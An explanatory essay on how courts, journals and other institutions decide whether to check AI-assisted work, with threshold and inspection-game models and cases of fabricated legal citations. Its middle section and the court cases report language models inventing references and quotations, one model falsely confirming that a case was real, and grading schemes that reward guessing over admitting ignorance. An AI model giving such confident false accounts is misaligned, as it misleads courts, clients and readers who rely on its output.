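# Default Distrust of AI-Assisted Work: What It Costs Courts, Science, Employers and Funders

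## What it means to presume honesty or fabrication

Default distrust is the rule that submitted work counts as unreliable until someone has checked or vouched for it. The opposite rule, the presumption of honesty, is to accept work at face value unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Courts, journals, employers and research funders have mostly relied on the presumption of honesty. Generative AI has since made it easy to produce a convincing brief, paper, job application or grant proposal, and many of these institutions have been moving towards default distrust.

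Suppose two judges receive the same brief, a written legal argument that cites thirty earlier cases. The first assumes that the cases exist and investigates only if the opposing lawyer reports that some, say three, seem not to. The second has a clerk look up all thirty before reading the argument. The judges may both believe, say, that one brief in a hundred cites a case that does not exist. They differ in how they treat a brief they know nothing about yet.

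A presumption is a rule for acting when the truth is unknown. It determines who must produce evidence and what happens to work that nobody has checked. Evidence law addresses both. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party a presumption works against must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court in the end, stays where it was. Under Rule 301 of the *Idaho Rules of Evidence*, if that party produces nothing, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved. To avoid this, the party needs only enough evidence that reasonable people could conclude the presumed fact is false.

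No judge applies Rule 301 to the citations in a brief, but the structure carries over. A trusting judge counts an unchecked citation as real unless someone who doubts it brings evidence, while a checking judge gives it no weight until the lawyer or the clerk finds the case, for which a photocopy would be enough. Default distrust therefore need not be an accusation. It settles who has to show that a case exists and leaves open whether anybody lied, though a lawyer whose citations are doubted may still feel accused.

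Most real rules lie somewhere between these two judges or a little beyond them.

| Rule | Who must produce evidence | What happens to unchecked work |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless flagged | Whoever doubts the work | It stands |
| Check some, at random or by risk | The doubter, except for the pieces picked out | It stands, but its author ran the risk of a check |
| Check everything | The submitter or the institution's staff, every time | It waits |
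| Refuse a whole class of work | Nobody: evidence about one piece makes no difference | The institution rejects it |

Medical journals' experience suggests how far practice can drift from the stated rule. On paper, journals accept a published study unless someone flags a problem. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025) report in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* that they flagged 891 papers they considered untrustworthy. By April 2024, publishers had decided only 263 of the cases, and in 227 of those they retracted the paper or attached a formal warning to it. The estimated median wait for a decision was 38 months. The other 628 papers were still standing, so in practice the journals kept presuming honesty even after a detailed complaint.

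The journal *Anaesthesia* took the opposite approach. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, had devised a statistical test of patients' characteristics at the start of a trial. If researchers really assign patients to groups at random, the groups should differ by about as much as chance predicts. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* recounts that Carlisle's 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials led to the retraction of 172 papers, and that in 2016 *Anaesthesia* decided to screen every randomised trial it received. The journal did that screening itself, but a later exercise shifted the work to authors. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which the journal asked them for the anonymised patient data and statistical code from every trial it sent for review.

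How far down the table an institution should go depends on how burdensome a check is and how much harm a missed fabrication does. The last row is different in kind because evidence can't change the outcome. A court that refused all AI-drafted briefs would throw out even those shown to be accurate.

### Truth, provenance and signal

That court would be answering a different question from the judge who has the cases looked up. People tend to confuse three questions: whether the content is true, who or what produced it (provenance), and whether it shows the submitter's ability or effort (signal).

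Suppose a lawyer has an AI system draft a brief from the facts of a dispute, looks up and reads every case in it, corrects two misreadings and signs. The brief is accurate, but because a machine wrote most of it, it shows little about whether the lawyer can write one unaided, although it does show some care. A judge deciding the dispute needs to know that the brief is accurate and can mostly do without the rest. A law professor who received the same text as coursework would mainly need to know whether the student could write it unaided, because that is what the assignment was meant to test.

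Work produced without AI can also be false. A person can invent a clinical trial without software, and a test for machine-written prose would not flag the paper.

Institutions can reasonably treat how a work was produced as evidence of whether it is accurate. If AI-drafted briefs contain invented cases more often than others, a judge who learns that AI drafted a brief is right to check it more carefully. Once someone has looked up the cases, though, knowing that AI drafted the brief no longer helps determine whether they are real. An institution that relies on this evidence without checking the work itself will reject accurate AI-drafted work and accept false work written by people.

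### Why institutions relied on trust

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *GhostCite*, a study of invented references in computer science, that research runs on a "presumption of trust": reviewers assume good faith and rarely verify everything. Of the reviewers they surveyed, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly. This is understandable because a paper may have 30 to 50 references, and when Xu and colleagues verified 2,530 doubtful ones by hand, it took 16 people about a month.

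Faking also took skill. To invent a court decision that would pass a quick look, a forger needed to know how judges write, which court would have heard the case and what the citation should look like. Somebody with that much skill could usually have found a real case. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that institutions built their procedures for a world in which certain proofs were informative because they were hard to fabricate. Official-looking paperwork was good evidence when few people could produce it, but its appearance carries almost no information once anyone can. Ferrara supports the argument with a handful of cases, mostly of fraud and impersonation, and does not try to measure the effect, but the logic does not depend on the number of cases.

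Institutions could also skip most checks because the person who signed the work had more to lose from a fabrication than the institution did. A lawyer who signs a brief, or a researcher who puts their name on a paper, risks losing a career over a proven lie.

Generative AI has removed the effort of faking, but far less of the effort of checking. Signing a document still puts the signer's reputation at stake, but this only deters people who know that what they are signing might be false. Ferrara warns that where fakes are everywhere and checking takes a lot of effort, societies may drift towards either credulity (believing convincing fakes) or cynicism (believing nothing, including what is true).

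### An older case for distrust

Some people had given up on the presumption of honesty before chatbots existed. Richard Smith, who edited *The BMJ*, a British medical journal, until 2004, published an essay on its website in 2021 titled *Time to assume that health research is fraudulent until proven otherwise?* His first example came from Ian Roberts, an epidemiologist in London. Roberts had written a systematic review, a study that pools the results of earlier trials, which showed that the drug mannitol halved deaths from head injury. A colleague then asked whether he knew that the trials had never happened. Roberts investigated and found that they hadn't. Their lead author claimed to work at an institution that did not exist, and some co-authors learned they had been listed only after publication. Prestigious journals had published the trials, and none had retracted them.

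Smith argues that presuming honesty keeps reviewers from looking for fraud. Smith recalls sitting on a panel in the 1990s that investigated a notorious British fraud. The statistician who had reviewed the study for the journal had found multiple problems but hoped that it was better done than it was reported. When asked, the statistician said that fraud had never crossed their mind. Nobody else has much reason to look, either. Researchers advance by publishing, publishers earn from volume, and universities lose by exposing their own staff. Smith concludes that people who write systematic reviews "must start by assuming that a study is fraudulent" until they have some evidence to the contrary.

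The evidence Smith has in mind is modest. It consists of proof that the researchers registered the trial, approval from an ethics committee, and perhaps a screening checklist of around 40 items, which Smith admits had not been fully evaluated. Roberts wanted to go further and discard all small trials run at a single centre. Cochrane, the organisation behind many of the most widely used systematic reviews, was more cautious. An editorial accompanying its new guidelines warned that there was no agreed definition of an untrustworthy study and that a wrong call could ruin an honest author's reputation.

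The essay drew its force from an estimate by Ben Mol, a professor of obstetrics and gynaecology in Australia, that people who assume a trial took place and was honestly reported are wrong about 20% of the time. Smith calls this Mol's "best guess", and much of the support for it comes from a single journal. Carlisle examined 526 trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* and judged that 73 (14%) contained false data and 43 (8%) were "zombies", meaning fatally flawed. Among the 153 trials for which individual patient data could be examined, Carlisle judged that 44% contained false data.

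Carlisle found false data in only six of the other 373 trials, for which he had no patient data. Perhaps reading a manuscript without its data misses nearly every fabrication, in which case the true rate is nearer to 44%. Or perhaps he mostly obtained data for trials that already looked suspicious, in which case 44% is a poor guide to the rate in the rest. Both are probably partly true.

Smith also gives figures by country from John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for work on unreliable research: false data in 7 of 7 trials from Egypt, 22 of 48 from China and 2 of 11 from Japan. These trials were submitted to the same journal, so the figures are not a separate line of evidence. Shivantha and colleagues, who include Mol, say Ioannidis based his estimate of hundreds of thousands of bad trials on Carlisle's results. They now think at least 25% of the trials that inform clinical practice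 are untrustworthy, partly because 95 of 374 trials failed a screening exercise on pregnancy and childbirth research. A trial that fails a screen was not necessarily invented. *Distribution of combined p-values* also mentions a figure of about 25%, but applies it to serious flaws of every origin, including honest mistakes.

Other fields may look better. One study of back and neck research is titled *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs do not suggest widespread non-random allocation*. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (2023) cites an estimate that only around 2% of researchers have ever been involved in misconduct. Even if that is right, the share of bad trials could be much higher, because a few people can produce a great many of them, as the researcher with 172 retractions did. So 20% is believable for trials in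 some areas of medicine but poorly supported for health research in general.

Smith's conclusion does not require a rate as high as 20%. The TRACT paper points out that even a rate a hundred times lower than Carlisle's would leave thousands of invented trials in circulation. The better objection is that reform does not require suspicion. In *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* (2024), Ioannidis lists measures such as registering studies and sharing data, and notes that none of them has to assume fraud; assuming waste is enough. Ioannidis adds, however, that Carlisle's findings have prompted a rethink about fraud. The objection is a good point about tone and motive, but a journal that will not consider a trial without its data still puts the burden of evidence on the author, whatever reason it gives.

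### How a language model invents a reference

Whoever made up the mannitol trials knew that there were no patients, but a lawyer can file an AI-drafted brief without knowing that a citation in it is invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer was sanctioned for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) mentions the case as an early example of harm.

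A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Without a search tool, it does not look anything up. Asked for a reference, it produces what Xu and colleagues describe as a combination of real author names, plausible titles and prestigious journals or conferences that commonly occur together in a field. Citation formats are easy to imitate because they are rigid. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in computer science, between 14% and 95% of the references did not exist, depending on the model.

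Why doesn't the model leave a blank? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation in two parts ("hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a model). Some facts follow a pattern, like spelling, and a model can learn the pattern. Others are arbitrary. Nothing about a person's name tells you their birthday or the title of their dissertation, so a model either memorised the fact or did not. Kalai and colleagues prove that any model can double as a device for sorting true statements from false ones, and that

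error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting true from false,

leaving aside some correction terms that are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For arbitrary facts that a model has barely seen, sorting is close to guesswork, so the writing goes wrong as well. They derive a rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, expect a model fresh from this first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Three chatbots, asked for the title of Kalai's own dissertation with no web search, gave three different titles, all false. Models seldom miss Einstein's. Most court decisions and most papers are a good deal more obscure than Einstein's dissertation.

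The other part is how developers grade models. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a model only 80% sure would do better to abstain.

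*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that one of the company's models has an internal mechanism, on by default, that makes it reply that it lacks the information. Signs of a familiar name switch the mechanism off. If the name is familiar but the particular fact is missing, the model makes up an answer. When the researchers artificially triggered the "known" signal, the model repeatedly answered that Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays chess. This would help explain why *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) lists real author names attached to fictitious titles among the typical forms of invented reference.

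Some bad citations refer to real sources. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or title. Similarly, a clerk who finds no match for a cited case may be looking at an invented case or a real one cited incorrectly.

Search tools help, but they did not eliminate fabricated citations in the systems that Rao and colleagues tested. The researchers collected web addresses cited by ten commercial systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them with search built in. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses had probably never existed, because they were dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine held no copy of the page from any date. The researchers then gave three models, one from each company, a small program that tests whether an address works,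 and dead addresses fell to under 1% of citations. A weaker model with the same program kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program checks only that a page exists, so somebody or something still has to read the page, or the case, to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

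## When checking everything is worth its cost

A judge who has a clerk look up every case in every brief pays for the clerk's time whether or not any case turns out to be invented. Six numbers determine whether the money is well spent. The base rate, p, is the share of submissions that contain a fabrication before any checking. L is the loss from accepting a fabricated submission, and c is the cost of checking one submission. The check catches a fabrication with probability d and wrongly condemns an honest submission with probability f. H is the harm from such a false positive.

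Accepting everything costs pL per submission on average. Checking everything costs c each time, plus p(1 − d)L for the fabrications that slip through and (1 − p)fH for the honest people it condemns. Checking is cheaper when

c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fH < pL,

which rearranges to

p > (c + fH) / (dL + fH).

Roughly, this is the cost of checking an honest submission divided by the loss that checking a fabricated one prevents.

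The numbers in this example are invented. A check costs $50, and a fabrication that gets through costs $5,000. The check catches 90% of fabrications but wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions, and each wrongful flag does $2,000 of harm. Checking everything is worth its cost when more than 70/4,520, or about 1.5%, of submissions contain a fabrication. If one brief in a hundred contains an invented case, accepting them all unchecked costs $50 a brief and checking them all costs about $75, so a judge is right to accept them unchecked. At one in twenty, accepting them costs $250 a brief and checking them costs $94.

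| Change to the example | Checking pays when the fabricated share exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| The check condemns 10% of honest submissions | 5.3% |
| The check costs $500 | 11.5% |
| The check is free | 0.4% |
| The check is free but condemns 10% of honest submissions | 4.3% |
| The institution counts only $500 of the loss | 14.9% |

A free check may not be worth running if it wrongly flags too many honest people. Fabrication must be more common to justify a free check that wrongly flags one honest person in ten than to justify a $50 check that wrongly flags one in a hundred. This matters for software meant to detect AI-written text, which costs almost nothing to run and has disputed error rates.

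The last row of the table is about who suffers the loss. When a journal publishes an invented trial, most of the damage falls on patients and other researchers, so a journal that considers only its own losses will check far too little. H falls on the submitter, so an institution that ignores it will check too much. If it ignored H entirely, it would start using the careless 10% check when the fabricated share reached 1.1%, when it should wait for 5.3%.

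### Refusing everything

Refusing a whole class of work costs (1 − p)H, the harm to all the honest people in it. With the false positive rate back at 1%, refusing beats checking only when more than about 78% of submissions are fabricated. In the example, the institution should therefore accept everything when the fabricated share is below 1.5%, check everything when it is between 1.5% and 78%, and refuse everything when it is higher. Without a check, it would have to switch directly from accepting to refusing when the share reached H/(H + L), about 29%. The same would be true if the check cost more than about $1,270, because checking would then never be the cheapest option.

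Doctors have worked with this three-way choice for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for both thresholds, and these match the formulas here when c is zero. It adds that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even when the probability lies between the two.

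They also found that intuition is a poor guide to these numbers. Doctors with no further test available should, by calculation, start tuberculosis treatment once the probability of disease reaches about 2–3%. When asked, most said they would wait until it was between 20% and 50%. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues offer is that doctors mind harming a healthy person through treatment more than letting a sick person come to harm without it. Editors may likewise mind rejecting honest work, which would be their own doing, more than accepting a fabrication, which somebody else committed. If so, they will tend to require too high a probability of fabrication before they refuse a submission.

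The formula treats d and f as fixed, but many checks produce a score and let the institution decide how high a score counts as a failure. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this choice makes testing look less worthwhile than it is. Suppose the check that condemns 10% of honest submissions could use a stricter cutoff that catches only 60% of fabrications but condemns only 1% of honest work. The threshold would fall from 5.3% to 2.3%. When fabrication is rare, a cutoff that condemns less honest work can be better even if it misses more fabrications.

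### More submissions than staff can check

A check can be worth its cost even when an institution lacks the staff to carry it out on every submission. Checking all N submissions that arrive in a year takes N × c, and staffing has to match. In the same example with 5% of submissions fabricated, suppose there are staff for 2,000 checks a year. When 2,000 submissions arrive, the staff check them all and miss ten fabrications. When 4,000 arrive, they can check only half. They miss ten fabrications in that half, and another hundred get through unchecked. The number of accepted fabrications rises from 10 to 110, though submitters are no less honest and the check is just as good.

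On these numbers the institution should hire more reviewers, since each check saves $156 more than it costs. But it may not have the money, and expert reviewers are hard to find at any price. It could instead check every submission less thoroughly. In the example, this works better than checking half of them thoroughly if the quicker check catches more than 45% of fabrications, which it often will. If three of a brief's thirty citations are invented, a clerk who looks up ten at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one, with a third of the work. If only one is invented, the chance is 33%.

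The institution can also choose whom to check. Suppose a quick screen sorts the 4,000 submissions into 1,000 with a fabricated share of 17% and 3,000 with a share of 1%. Checking only the smaller group lets 47 fabrications through. The larger group is below the 1.5% threshold, so not checking it is the right decision. The burden falls on honest people who resemble the risky group, perhaps because they are new or come from an unfamiliar institution.

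### What a threat of checking does

The analysis so far treats the fabricated share as fixed, like the prevalence of a disease. But some people fabricate on purpose, and they can respond to being checked. The economist Gary Becker formalised this idea for crime in 1968. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes his model, in which a criminal compares the gain from a crime with the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Since fines cost the state little and police cost a lot, the cheapest deterrent seems to be a very heavy penalty that the state rarely has to impose. Spengler, an economist at the University of York, summarises Becker's conclusion as maximum penalty with minimum detection.

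For submissions the comparison runs as follows. Someone saves s by fabricating instead of doing the work. The institution checks with probability q and punishes those it condemns with a penalty S. A fabricator expects to lose qdS. An honest submitter also runs a risk, of losing qfS to a false positive. So a person who cares only about the money will fabricate when

s > q(d − f)S.

False positives therefore weaken deterrence as well as hurting people, because a check that punishes the honest nearly as often as the dishonest gives people little reason to be honest. If, in the same illustration, s is $1,000 and S is $20,000 (real penalties vary widely), a checking rate of 5.6% is enough to deter dishonesty. If the penalty were under about $1,120, even checking everybody would not be enough.

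Generative AI probably raises s, because faking now takes so little effort, though AI also makes the honest version quicker to write.

This analysis is incomplete because the institution reacts too. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) reached that conclusion by treating crime as a game between criminals and police in which each side responds to the other. Economists call this the inspection game.

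Suppose 3% of submissions are fabricated. That is above the 1.5% threshold, so the institution checks everything. Fabricators get caught, others stop trying, and the share falls to 0.5%. Checking is no longer worth its cost, so the institution stops, and the fabricators come back. The only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing, has the fabricated share exactly at the checker's threshold and the checking rate exactly where fabricating breaks even. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the textbook version, in which checks never err. In that version, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, and the inspection rate equals the gain from violating divided by the penalty.

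In the example, the fabrication rate settles at 1.5% and the checking rate at 5.6%. Doubling the penalty to $40,000 halves the checking needed but doesn't change the fabrication rate. Cutting the cost of a check from $50 to $5 lowers the fabrication rate to about 0.6%. Tsebelis likewise advised governments to change the costs and rewards of enforcement for the police.

People depart somewhat from this theory when they play the game. Rauhut and Junker had 196 participants in Leipzig earn money in a quiz, then gave half of them the chance to steal from one another. The rest could pay to inspect and earned a reward for each theft they caught. The researchers ran 15 rounds with a light punishment and 15 with a heavy one, varying which came first. In theory, the heavier punishment should have cut inspection from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Instead it reduced both, and theft fell more. The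 players seem to have given more weight to their own gains and losses, and less to their opponents', than the theory allows. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with payoffs from empirical studies and also concluded that severity may affect offending.

Ishikawa and Fontanari get a similar result by simulation. In their model people copy whoever is doing better, and in populations of limited size high penalties often eliminate crime. But when inspectors are very few compared with the people they inspect, the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start, not on the penalties. Oddly, crime that starts out rare ends up universal, probably because inspectors who find nothing to catch give up, and once they all have, there are no inspectors left to copy. A real journal could hire a new checker, so the all-or-nothing ending is a product of the model. Still, an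 institution that disbands its checking team because fabrication is rare runs a version of this risk.

Heavier penalties probably reduce deliberate fabrication somewhat, but cheaper and more accurate checks reduce it in theory and, as far as anyone knows, in practice.

### Announcing the rate in advance

An institution can escape the resting point by publicly committing to a checking rate and keeping to it. If it announces that it will check a random 6% of submissions, just above the 5.6% at which fabricating breaks even, nobody who weighs the expected gains and losses will fabricate. The institution then pays about $4 per submission for checks on honest people, including false positives, compared with losses of about $77 per submission at the resting point.

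Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a more general version for an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, as in arms control. If the inspector commits to the same random rate as in the ordinary game, the other side behaves lawfully while any inspections remain, then violates at every opportunity once they run out. If everyone knows that an audit budget will be spent by October, violations can be expected in November. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field, describe this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

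A promise to audit is hard to keep, because if the announcement works, the auditors will find nothing year after year and somebody will propose cutting them. Submitters can anticipate this, so they may doubt the promise. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds outsiders can verify. A funder could do something similar by drawing its audits at random in public and publishing how many it completed.

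Commitment also lets an institution treat people differently. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a principal who decides what an agent may do and can pay to inspect. If the principal can commit fully, the best policy is to leave the most efficient agents uninspected, inspect the middle group at random, and exclude the least efficient. Agents in the middle group who pass an inspection are rewarded for having told the truth. Institutions seldom reward honest submitters this way, although a faster decision for those whose audits came back clean would cost little.

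### People who don't know they are fabricating

All of this assumes someone who has decided to fabricate. A lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief believing its cases are real is instead deciding whether to spend, say, $100 worth of time looking them up. If the lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the draft contains an invented case, skipping the lookup saves $100 for certain and risks the penalty only if the draft does contain one and the court checks it. With the same $20,000 penalty, the court would have to check 56% of briefs to make the lookup worthwhile, ten times the rate that stops a deliberate fabricator. A lawyer who thinks the chance is one in a thousand would not bother even if the court checked every brief.

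Raising the penalty also works on careless people, but only in proportion to the risk they think they are running. Correcting their idea of the risk, or making the lookup easier, may do more good. The inspection game also describes careless submitters poorly, because they don't stop when checking increases or start again when it decreases. The fabricated share therefore need not drift towards the checker's threshold. If carelessness alone keeps that share at 4%, the institution should go on checking everything, and the simple formula is a better guide than the game.

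### Did AI really leave checking expensive?

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that in science, too, AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible work far more than the effort of verifying it. Review can keep up only while checking every paper takes no more effort than the research community can supply. Ma calls the result "epistemic pollution", a term that includes careless work nobody would call fraud.

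The cost of generating a paper is not in the threshold formula. It matters because it changes N, the number of submissions, and also p if the newly cheap work is worse than the old. Ma has decent evidence on volume. In October 2025, for instance, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made papers without new results so quick to write.

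The evidence on checking is weaker. Ma relies mainly on two 2025 benchmarks to show that automated checking is poor. One tests how well models find serious errors in manuscripts, and the other tests how well they judge whether social science results can be reproduced. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

Ma also gives two reasons to doubt that better AI will solve the problem by itself. First, paper mills and careless authors can keep using bad tools however good the best ones become. That seems right, but it is only a reason not to count on better generators, and better checkers might still catch the bad work. Second, checking must happen paper by paper and is harder to run in parallel than writing. But writing also happens paper by paper, and an automated checker can run in as many copies as an automated writer. If AI made each check ten times cheaper while submissions rose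 tenfold, the total cost of checking would not change.

Whether that happens probably depends on what the check is for. Finding out whether a reference exists is a lookup, and software already does much of it, as Rao and colleagues showed by giving their models a link-checking program. Ma is mainly concerned with whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, where the argument is stronger. Nearly all the false data that Carlisle found was in trials whose patient data he could examine. A better reader of manuscripts, human or machine, cannot recover data that the authors never sent. Ma proposes that authors record the structure of their arguments in a form that others can check piece by piece.

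### Ranking professions by how far checking has eroded

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies similar reasoning across professions. "Human temporal learning" is Cao's term for knowledge that a person builds up by working on problems over a long time. An evaluator will try to tell such work from cheap AI output only when

g·Δq ≥ c_v,

where g is how reliably inspection can tell the two apart, Δq is the difference in their value and c_v is the cost of inspecting one item. Cao sorts professions into four stages. In clinical medicine verification is intact, because mistakes hurt patients. In law, penalties keep it going. In academic publishing and software security, volume has overwhelmed it. Content platforms are at the last stage and reward attention whatever the source.

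Cao describes what happens when evaluators stop checking. Suppose careful work is worth $1,000 and costs $600 to produce, while AI output is worth $200 and costs almost nothing. If buyers can't tell them apart, they pay the average value. Once careful work makes up less than half of the total, that average falls below $600 and careful producers start to leave, which lowers it further. Accepting everything can therefore drive out careful work, and L, the loss from a single fabrication, doesn't include this harm. Cao acknowledges that reputation, licensing or love of the work may keep some careful producers from leaving.

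The ranking is much less secure. Cao's condition leaves out the base rate of fabrication, except in an appendix that sets it aside for comparisons between professions. In the worked example, g·Δq would be about $4,500 against a checking cost of $50, which would meet the condition for inspecting. But if only one submission in ten thousand were fabricated, each $50 check would save 45 cents on average. A profession may therefore check little because it has given up or because there is little fabrication to find.

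Cao also measures none of the three quantities for any profession, so the order rests on examples. Cao's g concerns provenance, but the medical and legal examples, in which doctors review AI-written discharge summaries and lawyers check citations, concern accuracy. The medical procedure includes a doctor's review, but that doesn't show how many errors the review catches. Much of the evidence on publishing concerns a roughly 47-fold surge in formulaic papers drawn from one US health database, and these papers are mostly redundant rather than invented. Content platforms already rewarded attention before generative AI, so it is hard to say what has eroded there.

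The maintainer of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, reported that about 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. At least three quarters of the reports were therefore invalid and not AI-generated, so AI added to a problem that was already severe. The 95% share of bad reports is well above the 78% at which refusing everything saved money in the worked example, yet the maintainer considered dropping the cash rewards, not ignoring the reports. That makes sense if a genuine security hole is very costly to miss. With H at $50,000, refusing everything would save money only if more than about 99% of reports were bad.

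Cao writes that attorneys now check AI-generated briefs before filing because the penalties have made it too risky not to. Cao cites the sanctions decision in *Mata v. Avianca* and a 2023 standing order in which a federal judge in Pennsylvania told lawyers to certify their use of AI. Both documents record what judges did, but finding out whether lawyers changed their habits would require looking at the briefs they filed afterwards.

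## Fabricated citations in court filings

Court records allow a rough test of Cao's claim that penalties have made lawyers check AI-drafted briefs. Judges who catch an invented case often write about it, and several people now collect those accounts.

US courts normally trust a lawyer's citations, relying on the person who signs the filing and on the opponent to prevent or catch errors. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who files a paper in a federal trial court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their case. The opponent has good reason to read the cited cases and object to a bad one. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge John Bush of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains that judges wait for the parties to frame a dispute and that the system works only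 while lawyers and judges can rely on what they tell each other.

Rule 11, as quoted in *Maturin v. T-Mobile USA* (2025), lets a judge sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the party. The sanction can be a penalty paid to the court or, if the opponent asks for it, the opponent's legal fees. Appeals courts work under other rules. Their rule on frivolous appeals covers only costs and fees, so the Sixth Circuit fined the *Whiting* lawyers under its inherent authority, which it uses only against bad faith or something close to it. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits have fined lawyers for similar errors under a separate appellate rule on disciplining lawyers, and the Fifth also relied on its inherent authority.

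Courts can punish lawyers for fabricated citations whether or not the lawyers used AI. The *Whiting* judges asked the lawyers if they had used it, got no answer, and punished them for the fabrications.

### Invented cases, false quotations and misstated holdings

*Whiting* began with a dispute at a fireworks show in a Tennessee town. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact across three appeals, and listed them in an appendix that shows the different ways a citation can be wrong.

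Showing that a cited case does not exist can take several searches. One brief cited a Sixth Circuit decision called *Berg v. Knox County* on when a judge must step aside. The judges looked up its number on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found nothing. They also searched their own archive. The only document on Westlaw that cited a Sixth Circuit decision by that name was the brief itself. The judges then found three trial-court decisions with a similar name, but none discussed the subject.

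The brief also attributed three quotations to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision that contains none of them. It cited *Jones v. Hamilton County* for the claim that a certain sanctions law does not apply to people without lawyers, but the volume and page number belong to an unrelated case from another court. The Sixth Circuit decided a real *Jones v. Hamilton County* in 2023 and upheld sanctions under that same law.

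| Error | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation, then searching by name if nothing comes up |
| The case exists but does not contain the quotation | The full text of the opinion and a word search |
| The case exists but did not decide what the brief claims | Someone who reads the opinion and follows the argument |

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) also covers real cases that a later court has set aside. Lawyers can find these with a citator, a database of how later courts treated each decision. For the first row of the table, Hicks describes a tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Anyone can use it to look up a citation for free, and the version for software developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's collection. Hicks notes that the tool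 shows only whether a case exists.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from 2025, counsel wrote drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, used other AI systems to check for errors, and filed the briefs without rereading them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were false. Most of the cases were real, so checking only that they existed would not have helped much.

The brief in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) cited only real cases, but it quoted three passages that appear nowhere. It also said the Sixth Circuit had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. A court-appointed lawyer was challenging a similar increase, which the trial judge had imposed for the defendant's leadership role in drug dealing. An employee uploaded the case documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the owner of Westlaw, and the lawyer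 then worked on its draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious before reading the argument because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The lawyer in *Farris* had bought a product made for legal research, but such tools also make errors. *Hallucination‐Free* (2025), a study that the *Farris* judges cite, tested leading legal research tools and found error rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Developers have changed the tools since the study, but the lawyer got his in August 2025.

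Some false claims are harder to catch because the cited case doesn't mention the point. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test set of 3,396 claims about court decisions, includes statements that a court declined to consider an argument that nobody had made. It also includes plausible details, such as the length of a criminal sentence, that don't appear in the opinion. A word search that finds nothing doesn't prove such a claim false, because it might also find nothing for an accurate paraphrase, so somebody has to read the whole opinion to rule the claim out.

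### From a $5,000 fine to a lost case

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the airline's lawyers could not find seven decisions that opposing counsel had cited. The lawyers who had cited them stood by the citations. One had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, they also gave the court copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named on the false opinions. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided finding out the truth and then made misleading statements.

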